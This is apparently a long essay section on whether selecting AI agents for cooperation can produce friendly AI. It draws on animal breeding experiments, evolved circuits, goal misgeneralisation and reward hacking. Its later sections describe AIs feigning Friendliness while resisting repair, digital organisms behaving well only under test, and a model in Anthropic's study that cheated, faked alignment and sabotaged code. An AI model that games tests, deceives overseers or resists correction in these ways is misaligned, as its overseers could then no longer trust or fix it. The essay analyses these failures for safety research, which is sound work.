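*Superintelligence 20* reprints a reply by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who thinks Bostrom exaggerates the difficulty of giving an AI an ethical point of view. An AI that could manipulate people expertly would need to know what they consider moral, and Davis finds it hard to see why getting it to follow that morality should then be a technical problem. He suggests choosing a group of admirable people, all dead so that the AI cannot manipulate them, and telling the AI not to do anything that most of them would have seriously disapproved of.

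Davis has a point about understanding, since current language models can describe human moral views in detail. But selection is a poor way to make an AI that understands morality obey it, because an AI that used its understanding merely to pass the selection tests would score just as well.

### What would make a tournament safer

The 2001 text's conclusion is less absolute than the chess example suggests. Yudkowsky could think of no way to make undirected evolution acceptably safe. He wrote that directed evolution "might be made to work" but would still be substantially less safe than an AI that redesigns itself.

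The outcome depends heavily on which AIs the tournament starts with. If the organisers start with copies of an AI that already has a detailed picture of Friendliness, and test them in a decent range of contexts, a simple mutation that damages the goal may cause a failure in at least one test. A complex mutation could pass every test, but it would take much longer to appear, and Yudkowsky hoped that by then the AIs would have stopped relying on blind mutation.

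The AIs could also screen mutations before using them. In Yudkowsky's scheme, a first screen uses a tenth of the available capacity and ought to be good enough to catch every harmful mutation. A second screen uses all of it. If the second catches something the first missed, the organisers treat this as a mock catastrophe and abandon the tournament. He expects the second screen to catch a thousand harmful mutations that the first missed for every one that gets past both, so the organisers should be warned before that happens.

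That figure is a guess, and it assumes that most harmful mutations are easy to spot. It also assumes that at least one of the two screens can detect each kind of damage. The organisers would get no warning of damage that both screens missed.

Yudkowsky ends with a list of conditions under which a tournament "would probably work out okay":

- The first AI already has a goal system that can correct mistakes in its own goals.
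- Evolution works on separate components and leaves the goal system alone.
- The training scenarios distinguish Friendly AIs from others.
- Survival depends on performing tasks, with no real struggle to survive and reproduce.
- The organisers aim at Friendliness itself instead of human instincts such as reciprocity.
- Screening of mutations happens as early as possible.

The Friendly AI Game meets hardly any of these conditions, because whole agents compete for resources and the designers reward cooperation instead of Friendliness itself. Cannell's plan does better on the training scenarios, but it deliberately copies the human mechanism for altruism, and the agents in its most elaborate test struggle for power.

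### Engineers also modify and test

The philosopher Colin Allen questions the contrast between evolution and engineering in a commentary printed with Yudkowsky's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012). In Yudkowsky's account, engineers use a rigorous theory to select a design and then build it. Allen replies that engineering, like evolution, works by modifying designs received from the past. Engineers sometimes apply something designed for one context in another, always go through cycles of testing and refinement, and have no guarantee of reaching the best result. He also finds Yudkowsky's warnings about choosing the wrong target, or trusting a system outside the contexts in which it was tested, about as practical as telling a stockbroker to buy low and sell high.

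Allen's description of engineering is fair, and Yudkowsky had partly anticipated it. His 2001 text treats natural evolution as an extreme case of design and testing, with a designer of zero intelligence, which puts evolution and engineering on a single scale.

They still differ in how much the maker understands. Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft of the 2008 chapter, gives the example of a bridge that has to carry vehicles of up to 30 tons. Engineers can't predict the strength of every possible structure, but they can choose one they understand and add a safety margin. Their theory also covers loads that nobody has tried. A breeder who doesn't know why the winners cooperate has only the test results to go on. Allen's reply therefore narrows the objection so that it applies only to selection without understanding, and a breeder could answer part of it by studying how the winners work.

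### Values that change anyway

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, doubts that changing a goal always damages it. His essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) begins with AIs that are still developing towards human-level intelligence. According to his Value Learning Thesis, such an AI will very probably come to act on human values sincerely if people teach it those values consistently and thoroughly, through real interactions with humans, while its computing power is limited. He argues that because human values are complex, an AI with limited resources would find it easier to have them than to fake them, just as it is easier to tell the truth than to keep up many lies.

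If this is right, good behaviour in many different tests is better evidence than Yudkowsky allows. But a self-improving AI would soon have computing power to spare for pretence. Some bad motives also need no elaborate pretence. An agent that helps only those who can retaliate, for example, follows one simple rule.

His Value Evolution Thesis concerns an AI that improves itself. He imagines that it really has human values, studies each change before making it, and soon reverses any that turn out obviously bad. He still expects its values to become radically different from ours. Each version may be acceptable to the one before, but the small changes add up to something that its distant predecessors would find outrageous or incomprehensible. However, he expects the same of humans who cautiously upgraded their own brains. The thesis is that the AI and the humans would probably end up with much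 the same range of minds, as long as they start with the same values and agree that it doesn't matter much whether a mind runs on neurons or chips.

On this view, some changes that the formula counts as damage are ordinary moral development. Yudkowsky does not want to freeze today's values either. He and his colleagues point out that an AI programmed with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to re-establish slavery. But they think most random changes to values would be even worse than no change.

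Goertzel admits that his theses are vague and only very weakly justified, and that small differences between humans and AIs might grow over time. The bigger difficulty for a breeding plan is that the Value Evolution Thesis is about an AI that already has human values and isn't faking them, and a breeder cannot establish that from a tournament score.

### Repairing a damaged goal

Goertzel's cautious AI can undo a bad change, which the compounding formula does not allow. Suppose that in a large population each step damages 1 per cent of the intact goals, while people or other AIs repair 19 per cent of the damaged ones. If x is the share of AIs with intact goals, the share after the next step is

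0.99x + 0.19(1 − x).

The share of intact goals, x, stops changing when damage and repair balance. This happens when 0.01x = 0.19(1 − x), so x = 0.95. In the long run, 95 per cent of the goals are intact, however many steps there are. For any damage rate d and repair rate r, the long-run share is r/(r + d).

So errors need not accumulate, even if they never stop occurring. The danger then depends on how quickly somebody notices and fixes the damage. At these rates, a damaged goal lasts about five steps on average. That would be tolerable in an AI that sorts email, but an AI capable of seizing power might need only one step to do so.

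Repair requires a record of what the goal was and a way to detect that it has changed. Yudkowsky suggests keeping versions of the original AI to spot developing problems. He also proposes a "flight recorder", which logs every input to an AI running on fully deterministic hardware. Investigators could then reconstruct the AI's exact state at any past moment and find damage they had missed at first. A full check of a three-year-old project might take three years.

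A more serious problem is that the AI may not want to be repaired. Gandhi refuses the pill because of the values he has now, and an AI whose goal had changed for the worse would refuse to change back for the same reason. Yudkowsky expected a mature AI in this position to realise that it was now at odds with its programmers, and to pretend to be Friendly until it became superintelligent. *Superintelligence 20* notes that Bostrom also thought a superintelligent agent might be able to resist attempts to change its motives.

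Suppose that one damaging change in ten makes an AI resist repair successfully and for good, while repair works as before on the rest. The share of AIs with intact goals then develops as follows:

| Steps | No repair | Repair always possible | One damaged AI in ten resists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 96% | 95% |
| 100 | 37% | 95% | 87% |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | 95% | 37% |

Repair now slows the loss about tenfold but does not prevent it. Few AIs resist at first, but none of those that do return to the intact group, so that group eventually disappears. The early figures look reassuring, and the people in charge would see even less of the problem if the resisting AIs were feigning Friendliness.

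This rejoinder applies only to AIs that understand their situation well enough to resist. A chess program with a damaged goal would not hide the damage. Repair is therefore most reliable while systems are weak, and a breeder who relies on repair has to find the damage before the systems can hide it.

### AI systems made by training

Developers make today's leading AI systems by training neural networks. An algorithm measures how well a network does on a task, adjusts its weights to improve the result, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Unlike the changes in the chess tournament, these adjustments are not random, and the network does not have to reproduce. But training is still a search that keeps what scores well, not an exact design, and the developers do not fully understand what it has found.

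The premises about limited tests and untested side effects therefore apply to trained systems too. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky discussed neural networks alongside evolutionary programming and complained that users cannot see how a network makes its decisions. He feared that the field would develop mature, powerful techniques that produce unfriendly AI and could not be used to build Friendly AI without redoing three decades of work. The 2006 draft describes a path to catastrophe in which researchers accumulate working algorithms without deeply understanding the combined system, yet believe it will be friendly.

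Yudkowsky did not expect blind search to be an efficient way to build AI, but in the 2001 text he called evolution "a tool for turning brute computational force into intelligence". He also warned that evolutionary projects might win because they were popular and had ten times the funding and hardware of their rivals. Search with a great deal of computing power did win, though developers mostly use it to train networks rather than evolve them.

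The objection is therefore a weak reason to prefer current methods to breeding. If untested side effects rule out an evolved AI, they also rule out a trained one. Yudkowsky preferred an AI with a precisely specified goal that it would keep through every round of self-improvement, but nobody knows how to build one, so developers today have to choose between kinds of search, such as breeding and training. Selecting for cooperation could be the better choice if it came with more varied tests than ordinary training does, or with a better understanding of the selected systems.

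The premise about accumulating errors applies less directly. A trained model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, and exact copies introduce no errors. But developers retrain models and use one model's output to train another. Each of these counts as a step in the calculations above, and researchers could try to measure its rates of damage and repair.

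## Beetles, hens and foxes selected for restraint

Yudkowsky's objection assumes that selection acts only on what the tests measure, and that untested side effects survive along with the behaviour that passed. Breeding experiments on animals can test both premises. Biologists have selected flour beetles for small populations, hens for survival in shared cages, and foxes for tameness. Each time they got the result they selected for, though not always in the way people expected.

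### Wade's beetles

Until the mid-1960s, some biologists believed that animals limit their own breeding for the good of the group, a view that *Ronald Fisher and group selection* calls "naive" group selection. Vero Wynne-Edwards, for example, thought that predators hold back to avoid using up their prey. But a fox that has fewer cubs leaves more rabbits for every other fox, including those that breed as fast as they can.

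Restraint of this kind can evolve, but only under strict conditions. In *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (2007), Yudkowsky cites a simulation in which altruism reduces an individual's fitness by 3 per cent, and groups of pure altruists are twice as fit as purely selfish groups. In groups of 25, both types survive. If the groups have 50 members, or if the reduction is 6 per cent, the altruists die out.

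The biologist Michael Wade created conditions favourable to group selection in the laboratory, as he describes in *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium* (1976). For each treatment he set up 48 populations of 16 adult flour beetles each. After 37 days he counted the adults and chose which populations would supply the founders of the next 48. One treatment took founders from the largest populations and another from the smallest. In the control, every population supplied the founders of its own successor, so individuals could still outbreed others in the same population but no population could replace another.

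*The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* reports that after nine rounds, the populations selected for large size averaged 178 adults and those selected for small size averaged 20. Wade's controls had fallen from over 200 adults to about 50, so selection among individuals had cut their numbers by three quarters without anyone choosing small populations. Cannibalism probably contributed, because a beetle that eats another's eggs feeds itself by reducing the population. Choosing the largest populations mostly just kept numbers near their starting level, but that was about three and a half times the level in the controls.

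Yudkowsky was more interested in how the small populations stayed small. In his account, the adults adapted to eat eggs and larvae, especially female larvae, rather than restrain their breeding. He thinks believers in group selection failed to foresee anything like this because they began with an outcome they found beautiful and then looked for a reason evolution would produce it. He argues that if they had asked neutrally what selection for small populations would favour, they would have thought of cannibalism long before restraint.

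A commenter on the essay objected that its report of the experiment was not completely accurate, and Wade's results are more varied than the essay suggests. As a group, the small populations did not differ from the controls in any way that explained their size. When Wade examined them separately, he found that some had more cannibalism, while others developed more slowly or laid fewer eggs. The preference for female larvae does not appear in his paper. Some populations did breed less, but low fertility might be a sign of poor health rather than restraint.

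This weakens Yudkowsky's claim that cannibalism was the obvious result to expect, but it makes the breeder's problem harder. Selecting the same species by the same criterion in the same laboratory led to different behaviour in different populations. Someone who had closely studied one small population and found only slow development would have been wrong to assume the others were equally harmless.

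Wade wanted to know whether populations would respond to selection among groups, and they did within a few generations. In an article about a 2026 review of this field, Indiana University presents the beetles as early evidence that selection on groups is real and measurable.

### Muir's hens

Hens that share a cage often peck one another, sometimes to death, and farmers trim their beaks to limit the damage. In 1982 William Muir, an animal scientist at Purdue University, began a breeding experiment to produce hens that could live together safely. He housed the daughters of each cock together in cages of nine, then selected or rejected the whole family (Muir, 1996, *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*). He selected families on both survival and egg production, according to a companion paper (Craig and Muir, 1996).

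Between the second generation and the sixth, the share of hens that died within a year fell from 68 per cent to 8.8 per cent. Most of this improvement had happened by the third generation. The average number of eggs per hen housed, which includes hens that died early, rose from 91 to 237 a year.

Most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer. Average survival rose from 169 days to 348, and the rate of laying rose from 52 to 68 eggs per 100 hen-days. Multiplying days by rate gives about 88 eggs per hen at the start and 237 at the end, close to the figures Muir reported. Longer survival alone would have raised the total to about 181, and faster laying alone to about 115.

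Muir also kept an unselected line in single-bird cages, where no hen could attack another. Its mortality in the sixth generation was 9.1 per cent, so the selected hens died no more often in shared cages than unselected hens did alone. But this comparison doesn't show how many unselected hens would have died in shared cages in the same year, so part of the improvement could have come from better conditions instead of better genes.

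### Why the best layers were the most aggressive

Selecting individual hens had made aggression worse. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* uses poultry breeding as a lesson for how universities reward researchers. It explains that the most productive hens in a coop are also the ones that peck and cannibalise the others. A breeder who picks the best layers therefore picks hens that succeed partly by harming their neighbours.

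Breeders can separate the two sides of this. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* distinguishes a gene's direct effect, on the animal that carries it, from its associative effect, on the animals around it. Suppose that a hen's genes change its own output by d eggs and the output of each cage-mate by s eggs. In a cage of n hens, adding this hen in place of an ordinary one changes the total by

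d + (n − 1)s.

Individual records show that an aggressive hen lays more than its neighbours, but not that it causes them to lay less. Suppose aggression makes a hen lay 10 more eggs and makes each of its eight cage-mates lay 5 fewer. A breeder using individual records would keep its offspring because it lays 15 more eggs than each cage-mate, although the cage as a whole has lost 30. Once every hen is aggressive, each gains 10 eggs from its own behaviour and loses 40 to the others, so each lays 30 fewer than before the breeding started. The donation game has the same problem. Muir avoided this problem in hens by selecting whole cages instead of individuals, so the score included the harm to cage-mates.

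The history of one commercial strain, Dekalb XL, fits this account. *The Impact of Early-Life Cecal Microbiota Transplantation on Social Stress* reports that the strain's egg production rose significantly over more than 20 years of selection, while deaths from aggression and related behaviour among hens with untrimmed beaks rose about tenfold. The two thus rose together, at least until the violence did enough harm to cancel the gain in production.

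*Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* summarises an experiment with Japanese quail that provides a cleaner comparison, because the breeders selected two lines for weight under the same conditions. The birds had to compete for food because they could feed only once a day and had limited access to the feeder. In one line, the breeders considered only each bird's direct effect on its own weight. In the other, they also counted its effect on its companions. After 23 rounds of selection, the line selected for both effects had gained about half a gram per round, with a wide margin of error. The line selected only for direct effects had gained nothing, and its mortality had increased.

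The direction of such side effects is hard to predict from the trait being selected. *A Hypothesis and Review of the Relationship between Selection for Improved Production* cites research in which selecting for more eggs made hens more aggressive, and a study in which selecting for the body weight of young poultry reduced aggression.

Muir's success also depended on how he arranged the groups. Besides small groups and little migration, *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups* lists two conditions that help group selection: members are closely related, and no survivor of a failed group breeds. The four conditions rarely occur together in nature, but a breeder can impose them with cages. Relatedness may not always be necessary, since Wade got a response from beetles he had grouped at random.

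### The farm foxes

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Siberia to test whether selection for tameness alone could explain how wild animals became domestic. He started with 30 males and 100 females, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. Lyudmila Trut, who took over the experiment after his death, described it in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999).

An experimenter tested each pup monthly from the age of one month, offering it food while trying to stroke and handle it. The team graded the foxes at seven or eight months. Foxes in the lowest class fled or bit. Those in the next class let people touch them but showed no friendliness, and those above them wagged their tails and whined. Only about 20 per cent of the females and at most 5 per cent of the males went on to breed. The team did not train the foxes and limited their contact with people, so that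 tameness would reflect inheritance more than experience.

By the sixth generation the team had to add a new top class, the "domesticated elite", for pups that whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters as dogs do. This class made up 18 per cent of pups in the tenth generation, 35 per cent in the twentieth, and 70 to 80 per cent by the time Trut wrote.

Belyaev's rule did not specify how a fox should become tame. One change was that selected pups began to show fear at about nine weeks or later, compared with about six weeks for unselected pups. This delay gave them more time to get used to people. Their blood levels of stress hormones also fell, to slightly more than half those of a control group by the twelfth generation.

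Trut reported other changes that nobody had selected for. White patches appeared in the eighth to tenth generations, followed by floppy ears and curled tails, and later by shorter legs and tails. Biologists call these traits the domestication syndrome, because similar traits occur in dogs, pigs and other domestic animals. The experiment became the standard example of how selecting for one kind of behaviour can change an animal's whole body.

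Trut's own figures are a reason for caution, because the difference between the selected foxes and the others varied widely by trait. A white star was present in about 12 per cent of the selected foxes and less than 1 per cent of the others. Floppy ears, perhaps the most famous of the traits, occurred in 0.23 per cent of the selected foxes and 0.17 per cent of the others.

Kathryn Lord, Greger Larson and colleagues traced Belyaev's animals to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had bred foxes since the late nineteenth century, in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2020). Photographs from long before Belyaev's experiment show Canadian farm foxes with white markings and friendly behaviour. Some of the supposedly new traits were therefore already present in the ancestral stock and could have become more common through inbreeding or random drift in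 a small population. Trut and two colleagues rejected the comparison with Canadian farm foxes in a reply, *Belyaev's and PEI's Foxes: A Far Cry*. PEI stands for Prince Edward Island, the centre of Canadian fox farming.

The criticism does not undermine the finding that the foxes became tamer, but it does make them weak evidence that selecting for one trait brings unrelated ones with it. The increase in violence among commercial hens is a better example. Belyaev's founding foxes were also already tamer than wild foxes after generations on fur farms, which helps explain how quickly their descendants changed. Yudkowsky similarly argued that much in an AI tournament depends on the system the organisers start with.

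### What each score counted

The hens' result was useful because the most damaging way for a hen to get ahead also lowered her cage's score. A hen that killed a cage-mate gained a place at the feeder but left the cage with one fewer layer. Wade's count of adult beetles had no such safeguard, because eating an egg and not laying one both reduced the next count by one. Selection therefore could not favour restraint over cannibalism. If Muir had selected for cages with the fewest hens alive after a year, he would presumably have bred hens that killed their cage-mates.

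The beetles are therefore disturbing mainly to someone who expected small populations to be peaceful. A designer makes the same assumption when they reward AI agents for an outcome and expect them to reach it by being considerate.

Muir's score was better but still incomplete. He took the fall in deaths as evidence that the hens' well-being had improved, which is reasonable, since being pecked to death is very bad for a hen. But hens might survive together because they are gentle or because they are too listless to fight, and either kind could score well. Someone who wants gentle hens would therefore have to watch how they behave, though a farmer who only wants eggs may not care about the difference.

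The hens and foxes also differed in who benefited from their behaviour. Muir's hens became safer for one another, and the farmer gained because live hens lay eggs, but the selection rule did not take into account how the hens treated the farmer. Belyaev's team selected foxes by how each one behaved towards a person, so the foxes became friendly to people.

Selecting teams of AI agents only by their joint output would be like Muir's selection of hens. It would remove agents that sabotaged their teammates, but not agents that harmed people outside the team.

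## Evolved circuits, trained agents and humans in new conditions

Muir tested his hens in the same kind of cage they had been selected in. A breeder of AI systems needs the selected systems to behave well in new conditions too. Experiments in electronics, simulation and machine learning show two ways a system can fail there. It may work less well, or it may work as well as before but towards a goal nobody wanted.

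### Thompson's tone detector

In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used artificial evolution to design an electronic circuit that could tell two tones apart. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes how he ran the whole process on a real chip instead of in a simulation. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic cells that a computer can rewire by loading new settings. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of the grid. A string of 1,800 bits determined what each cell did and how it connected to its neighbours.

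The circuit had to hold its output at 5 volts for one tone and at 0 volts for the other, where the tones were square waves of 1 and 10 kilohertz. This would be easy with a clock, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. A cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, so the circuit had to measure time with parts about 100,000 times faster than the signals. Many people thought the task was impossible.

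Evolution began with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one onto the chip, played ten half-second bursts of the two tones in random order, and scored the string by the difference between the circuit's average outputs for the two tones. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The other 49 places went to offspring of the higher-ranked strings, with an average of 2.7 random changes each. The best circuit in the first generation produced 5 volts regardless of the input. After about 4,100 generations, which took around two weeks, the best circuit appeared to work perfectly.

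Thompson then looked for cells the circuit could do without. A program froze the output of a randomly chosen cell, tested the circuit again, and unfroze the cell if the score fell. This left 32 cells that the circuit needed, and some of them had no connection through which they could affect the output. One cell's output was not connected to anything, yet freezing it severely disrupted the circuit. Thompson suspected that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

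An engineer working from the wiring diagram would have removed those cells as useless. Researchers traced the cells' effect to small changes in the timing of nearby signals, but could not explain how the circuit measured the length of a pulse. They found that the circuit returns to the same stable state in every cycle of the input, which makes a sudden failure after long use very unlikely. Studying a selected system can therefore rule out some dangers even when nobody fully understands how it works.

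The strange design follows from how Thompson tested the circuits. In *On Evolvable Hardware*, Gordon and Bentley recommend judging an evolving circuit only by its behavior, because this allows evolution to find designs that engineers would miss. But evolution can then also use anything that stays the same throughout the tests. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* says that in hardware experiments in general, circuits can use constant features of their surroundings that the experimenter never specified.

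### Heat, cold and other silicon

Temperature was one such feature. During evolution the chip stayed within about 5 degrees of 31°C, and the finished circuit worked perfectly over that range. Thompson then tested it outside the range. At 43°C its output for the 10-kilohertz tone dropped to 0 volts for a small fraction of the time, and at 23.5°C its output for the 1-kilohertz tone occasionally jumped to 5 volts. The circuit had no time reference except the behaviour of its own components, which changes with temperature.

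These failures were milder than later accounts suggest. The circuit tolerated some change in temperature and lost accuracy gradually, whereas *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and robots, states that it worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory. The circuit also worked well on tones that were not used during its evolution. At the usual temperature, it gave a steady 5 volts for every frequency tested above 4.5 kilohertz and a steady 0 volts for every one below 1.6 kilohertz. It therefore generalised better to new tones than to new temperatures, and a breeder could not have predicted this from its score.

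The evolved circuit also depended on the particular piece of silicon. When Thompson loaded the final population into another region of the same chip, the best circuit lost about 7 per cent of its fitness. It also performed worse on a different chip of the same model. However, another member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score in the new region, and after 100 more generations the population had a perfect circuit again. When Thompson moved this population back to the original region, the best circuit again got worse, but another one worked perfectly.

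This is a reason for a breeder to keep a varied population instead of only the winner. Thompson found the better circuit because he could test the whole population in the new region. The runners-up are of little use, however, if the breeder learns about the new conditions only when a released system fails in them.

### Adding variation to the tests

Thompson proposed to test each candidate circuit on about ten chips from separate batches, held at different temperatures and run at different supply voltages. A circuit that relied on the quirks of one chip would score badly on the others. *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (Thompson, 1998) and *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (Thompson and Layzell, 2000) extended selection to several chips and temperatures.

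The first circuit was reliable over the 10-degree range in which it evolved, which gives some reason to expect the method to work. By the same reasoning, the method protects only against the kinds of variation the tests include, so a circuit tested at many temperatures might still fail next to a strong radio transmitter.

Testing candidates in every combination of conditions soon becomes impractical. Each test took five seconds. Ten chips, five temperatures and three voltages give 150 combinations, so testing them one after another would take 12.5 minutes per candidate and almost six years for 5,000 generations. Thompson planned to run the chips in parallel, each in its own conditions. He accepted that this would not cover every combination, but hoped it would make a general solution easier for evolution to find than a specialised one.

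Evolution sometimes finds a robust solution without anyone planning it. Lehman and colleagues describe how Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small wheeled robots to drive towards a light. Many of the robots spun their way to the light instead of making delicate turns to the left and right, which is the textbook solution. Spinning looked inefficient, but it worked at higher speeds, coped better with hardware differences between robots, and was less likely to leave them stuck in corners. Far more of the possible designs led to spinning than to the textbook solution, so evolution was more likely to find spinning.

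### Organisms that played dead

The easy solution can also be a pattern that the experimenters put into the test by accident. Another team in the collection wanted to evolve neural networks that learn which foods are poisonous. They changed which foods were poisonous in every generation so that evolution could not build in the answer. The best networks ignored nearly everything about the food. The experimenters had always alternated food and poison, so a network could succeed by doing the opposite of whatever had just been right. In a random order, this rule would be correct only half the time. The researchers fixed this by shuffling the items.

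Charles Ofria's experiment is closer to the problem a breeder of cooperative AI would face. He worked with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to stop them from evolving to replicate faster. His system moved each new mutant to a separate test environment, measured how fast it replicated, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level at first, then began to rise again.

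Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved not to replicate when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then replicated quickly in the main environment. They did this without any understanding of their situation, because selection had simply kept programs that behaved differently in the two environments. The agents in the simulated worlds that help only when watched, however, would need some understanding of their situation.

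He then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. This helped, but some organisms began to perform the tasks that sped up their replication only part of the time. Suppose an organism does so with probability p, independently on each occasion. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and then replicates faster on any given occasion with probability p. The chance of both is

p(1 − p),

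which is highest at p = 1/2, where it equals one quarter. With ten tests the expression becomes p(1 − p)¹⁰. The best value of p falls to 1/11 and the chance of success to about 3.5 per cent. More tests make this strategy less profitable, but they don't eliminate it.

Ofria finally succeeded by measuring replication rates in the main environment instead of relying on a separate test. He tracked the rates along each line of descent and removed any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors. A breeder could do the same with AI systems after release, but only for harms that people can detect and undo in time.

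Lehman and colleagues were looking for surprises when they chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, so the collection shows what can happen in an evolutionary experiment but not how often it happens.

### Losing competence and pursuing the wrong goal

Thompson's circuit could no longer do its job reliably in the heat. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this kind of failure a failure of capability. They contrast it with goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system stays competent in new conditions but pursues a different goal from the intended one. They consider goal misgeneralisation potentially more dangerous because a competent system with the wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes, whereas an incompetent one can cause accidents.

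Their definition compares two explanations of the path τ that a system takes in the new conditions. Either the system was pursuing some goal, in which case the path had probability p_agt(τ), or it was following a fixed rule from observations to actions without any goal, in which case the probability was p_dev(τ). Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the system earns little reward and, on average,

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

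The researchers tested the calculation on constructed paths on a small grid. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that a goal-directed agent had produced the paths that led straight to the goal's old position, and about 0.07 for paths that wandered at random after the starting point had changed. The calculation becomes impractical in larger worlds, so in their main experiments the researchers judged the goal from the agent's behaviour.

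The best known of these experiments uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which is the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained a neural network on 100,000 different levels, with the coin always at the far right. When they then placed the coin at random, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

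The team found similar results in other games:

| Game | In training | In the new conditions | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right end | Coin anywhere | Ran to the right end |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with symbols | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem 89 per cent of the time |
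| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

The maze with symbols shows that training may leave the intended goal ambiguous. Training gave no indication of whether colour or shape mattered, so the yellow gem was as reasonable a choice as the red line. Cooperation tests that include only artificial partners leave it similarly unclear how the winners would treat humans.

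### How often the CoinRun agent got the coin

An agent's score alone may not show that it has learned the wrong goal. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, repeated the experiment and found that the trained agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, but did not look for it when it wasn't on the way. A baseline agent got the coin in 55.50 per cent of levels, because the coin often lies on the way. The researchers thought the remaining 3.63 points might come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Without the baseline, the trained agent might seem to want coins but not be very good at finding them.

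Langosco and colleagues used a similar comparison, measuring how often an agent would pick up a coin it could not see. Their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that could not see it would, so it may not have been completely indifferent to coins.

The researchers also tested whether the agent was aiming for the wall at the end of each level or just moving right. They made the wall permeable, and in all 114 cases in which the agent reached it, the agent carried on through. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates how much reward to expect, gave its highest values when the agent was next to the wall. The critic and the part that chooses actions had learned different wrong targets. A judge who examined only the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

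This is a potential problem for plans such as Cannell's, in which judges would try to read an agent's thoughts, because the judges would have to know which part of the system controls its actions.

### Moving the coin during training

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin in the new levels. Raising that percentage helped further. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level. The agent could then find coins anywhere, even though it had never seen one on the left in training.

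The maze agent needed more variation in training than the CoinRun agent. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere within a region in the top right corner, and enlarged the region from one experiment to the next. The agent's results improved as the region grew, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though location was no longer a reliable guide to the cheese. The 2 per cent figure from CoinRun is therefore not a general rule.

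A selection model helps to explain why even rare exceptions can matter. Suppose a breeder copies agents in proportion to the coins they collect. One type always gets the coin, while the other always runs right and picks up a randomly placed coin 55.5 per cent of the time. If 2 per cent of the levels have random coins, the runner's average score is

0.98 + 0.02 × 0.555 = 0.991.

The coin-seeker scores 1, which gives it an advantage of about 0.9 per cent per generation. At that rate, it would take about 500 generations to grow from 1 per cent of the population to half. If 20 per cent of the levels had random coins, it would take about 50 generations. If none did, its share would change only by chance.

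This assumes that seeking coins does not lower an agent's score. If recognising the coin lowered the score by 1 per cent, the runner would win at 2 per cent random placement, and selection would favour the coin-seeker only if random placement were slightly more common. Such a penalty is plausible, because Langosco and colleagues expect the goals that agents learn by mistake to be simpler than the intended ones, or to provide more frequent feedback.

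A preference for simple solutions can therefore help or hinder a designer. Gordon and Bentley describe pattern-recognition circuits whose designers favoured circuits with short descriptions so that they would generalise robustly. In CoinRun, "move right" is probably simpler than "find the coin", so a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong goal.

These remedies all depend on knowing what to vary. CoinRun's levels already differed in layout, obstacles and enemies. The agent learned to play well from this variety, but it did not learn the intended goal. A cooperation test could, for example, vary the partner's ability to retaliate.

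Another approach is to let the agent learn from the new conditions. The *CoinRun* paper describes a method called ACE, which continues to train the agent on levels with randomly placed coins but gives it no information about rewards there. The paper reports that this agent generalised to the correct goal. The method still needs access to the new conditions.

### Good in chat, bad in other tasks

CoinRun agents are small networks that play one game. In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a study of similar problems in large language models, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. It also happens in evolution. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolved program that deleted the files containing the correct answers, after which it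 and all its rivals received full marks.

Anthropic's researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from the company's real training process that were open to this kind of cheating. The model learned to cheat, as they had expected. It also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share its developers' aims, and tried to sabotage code, including code for the study itself.

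The researchers next applied ordinary safety training, using prompts that resembled chats. Afterwards the model behaved well in tests that looked like chats, but it continued to misbehave in agentic tasks, where a model uses tools and carries out many steps by itself. Good behaviour did not fully carry over from chats, the selection context of the safety training, to other work.

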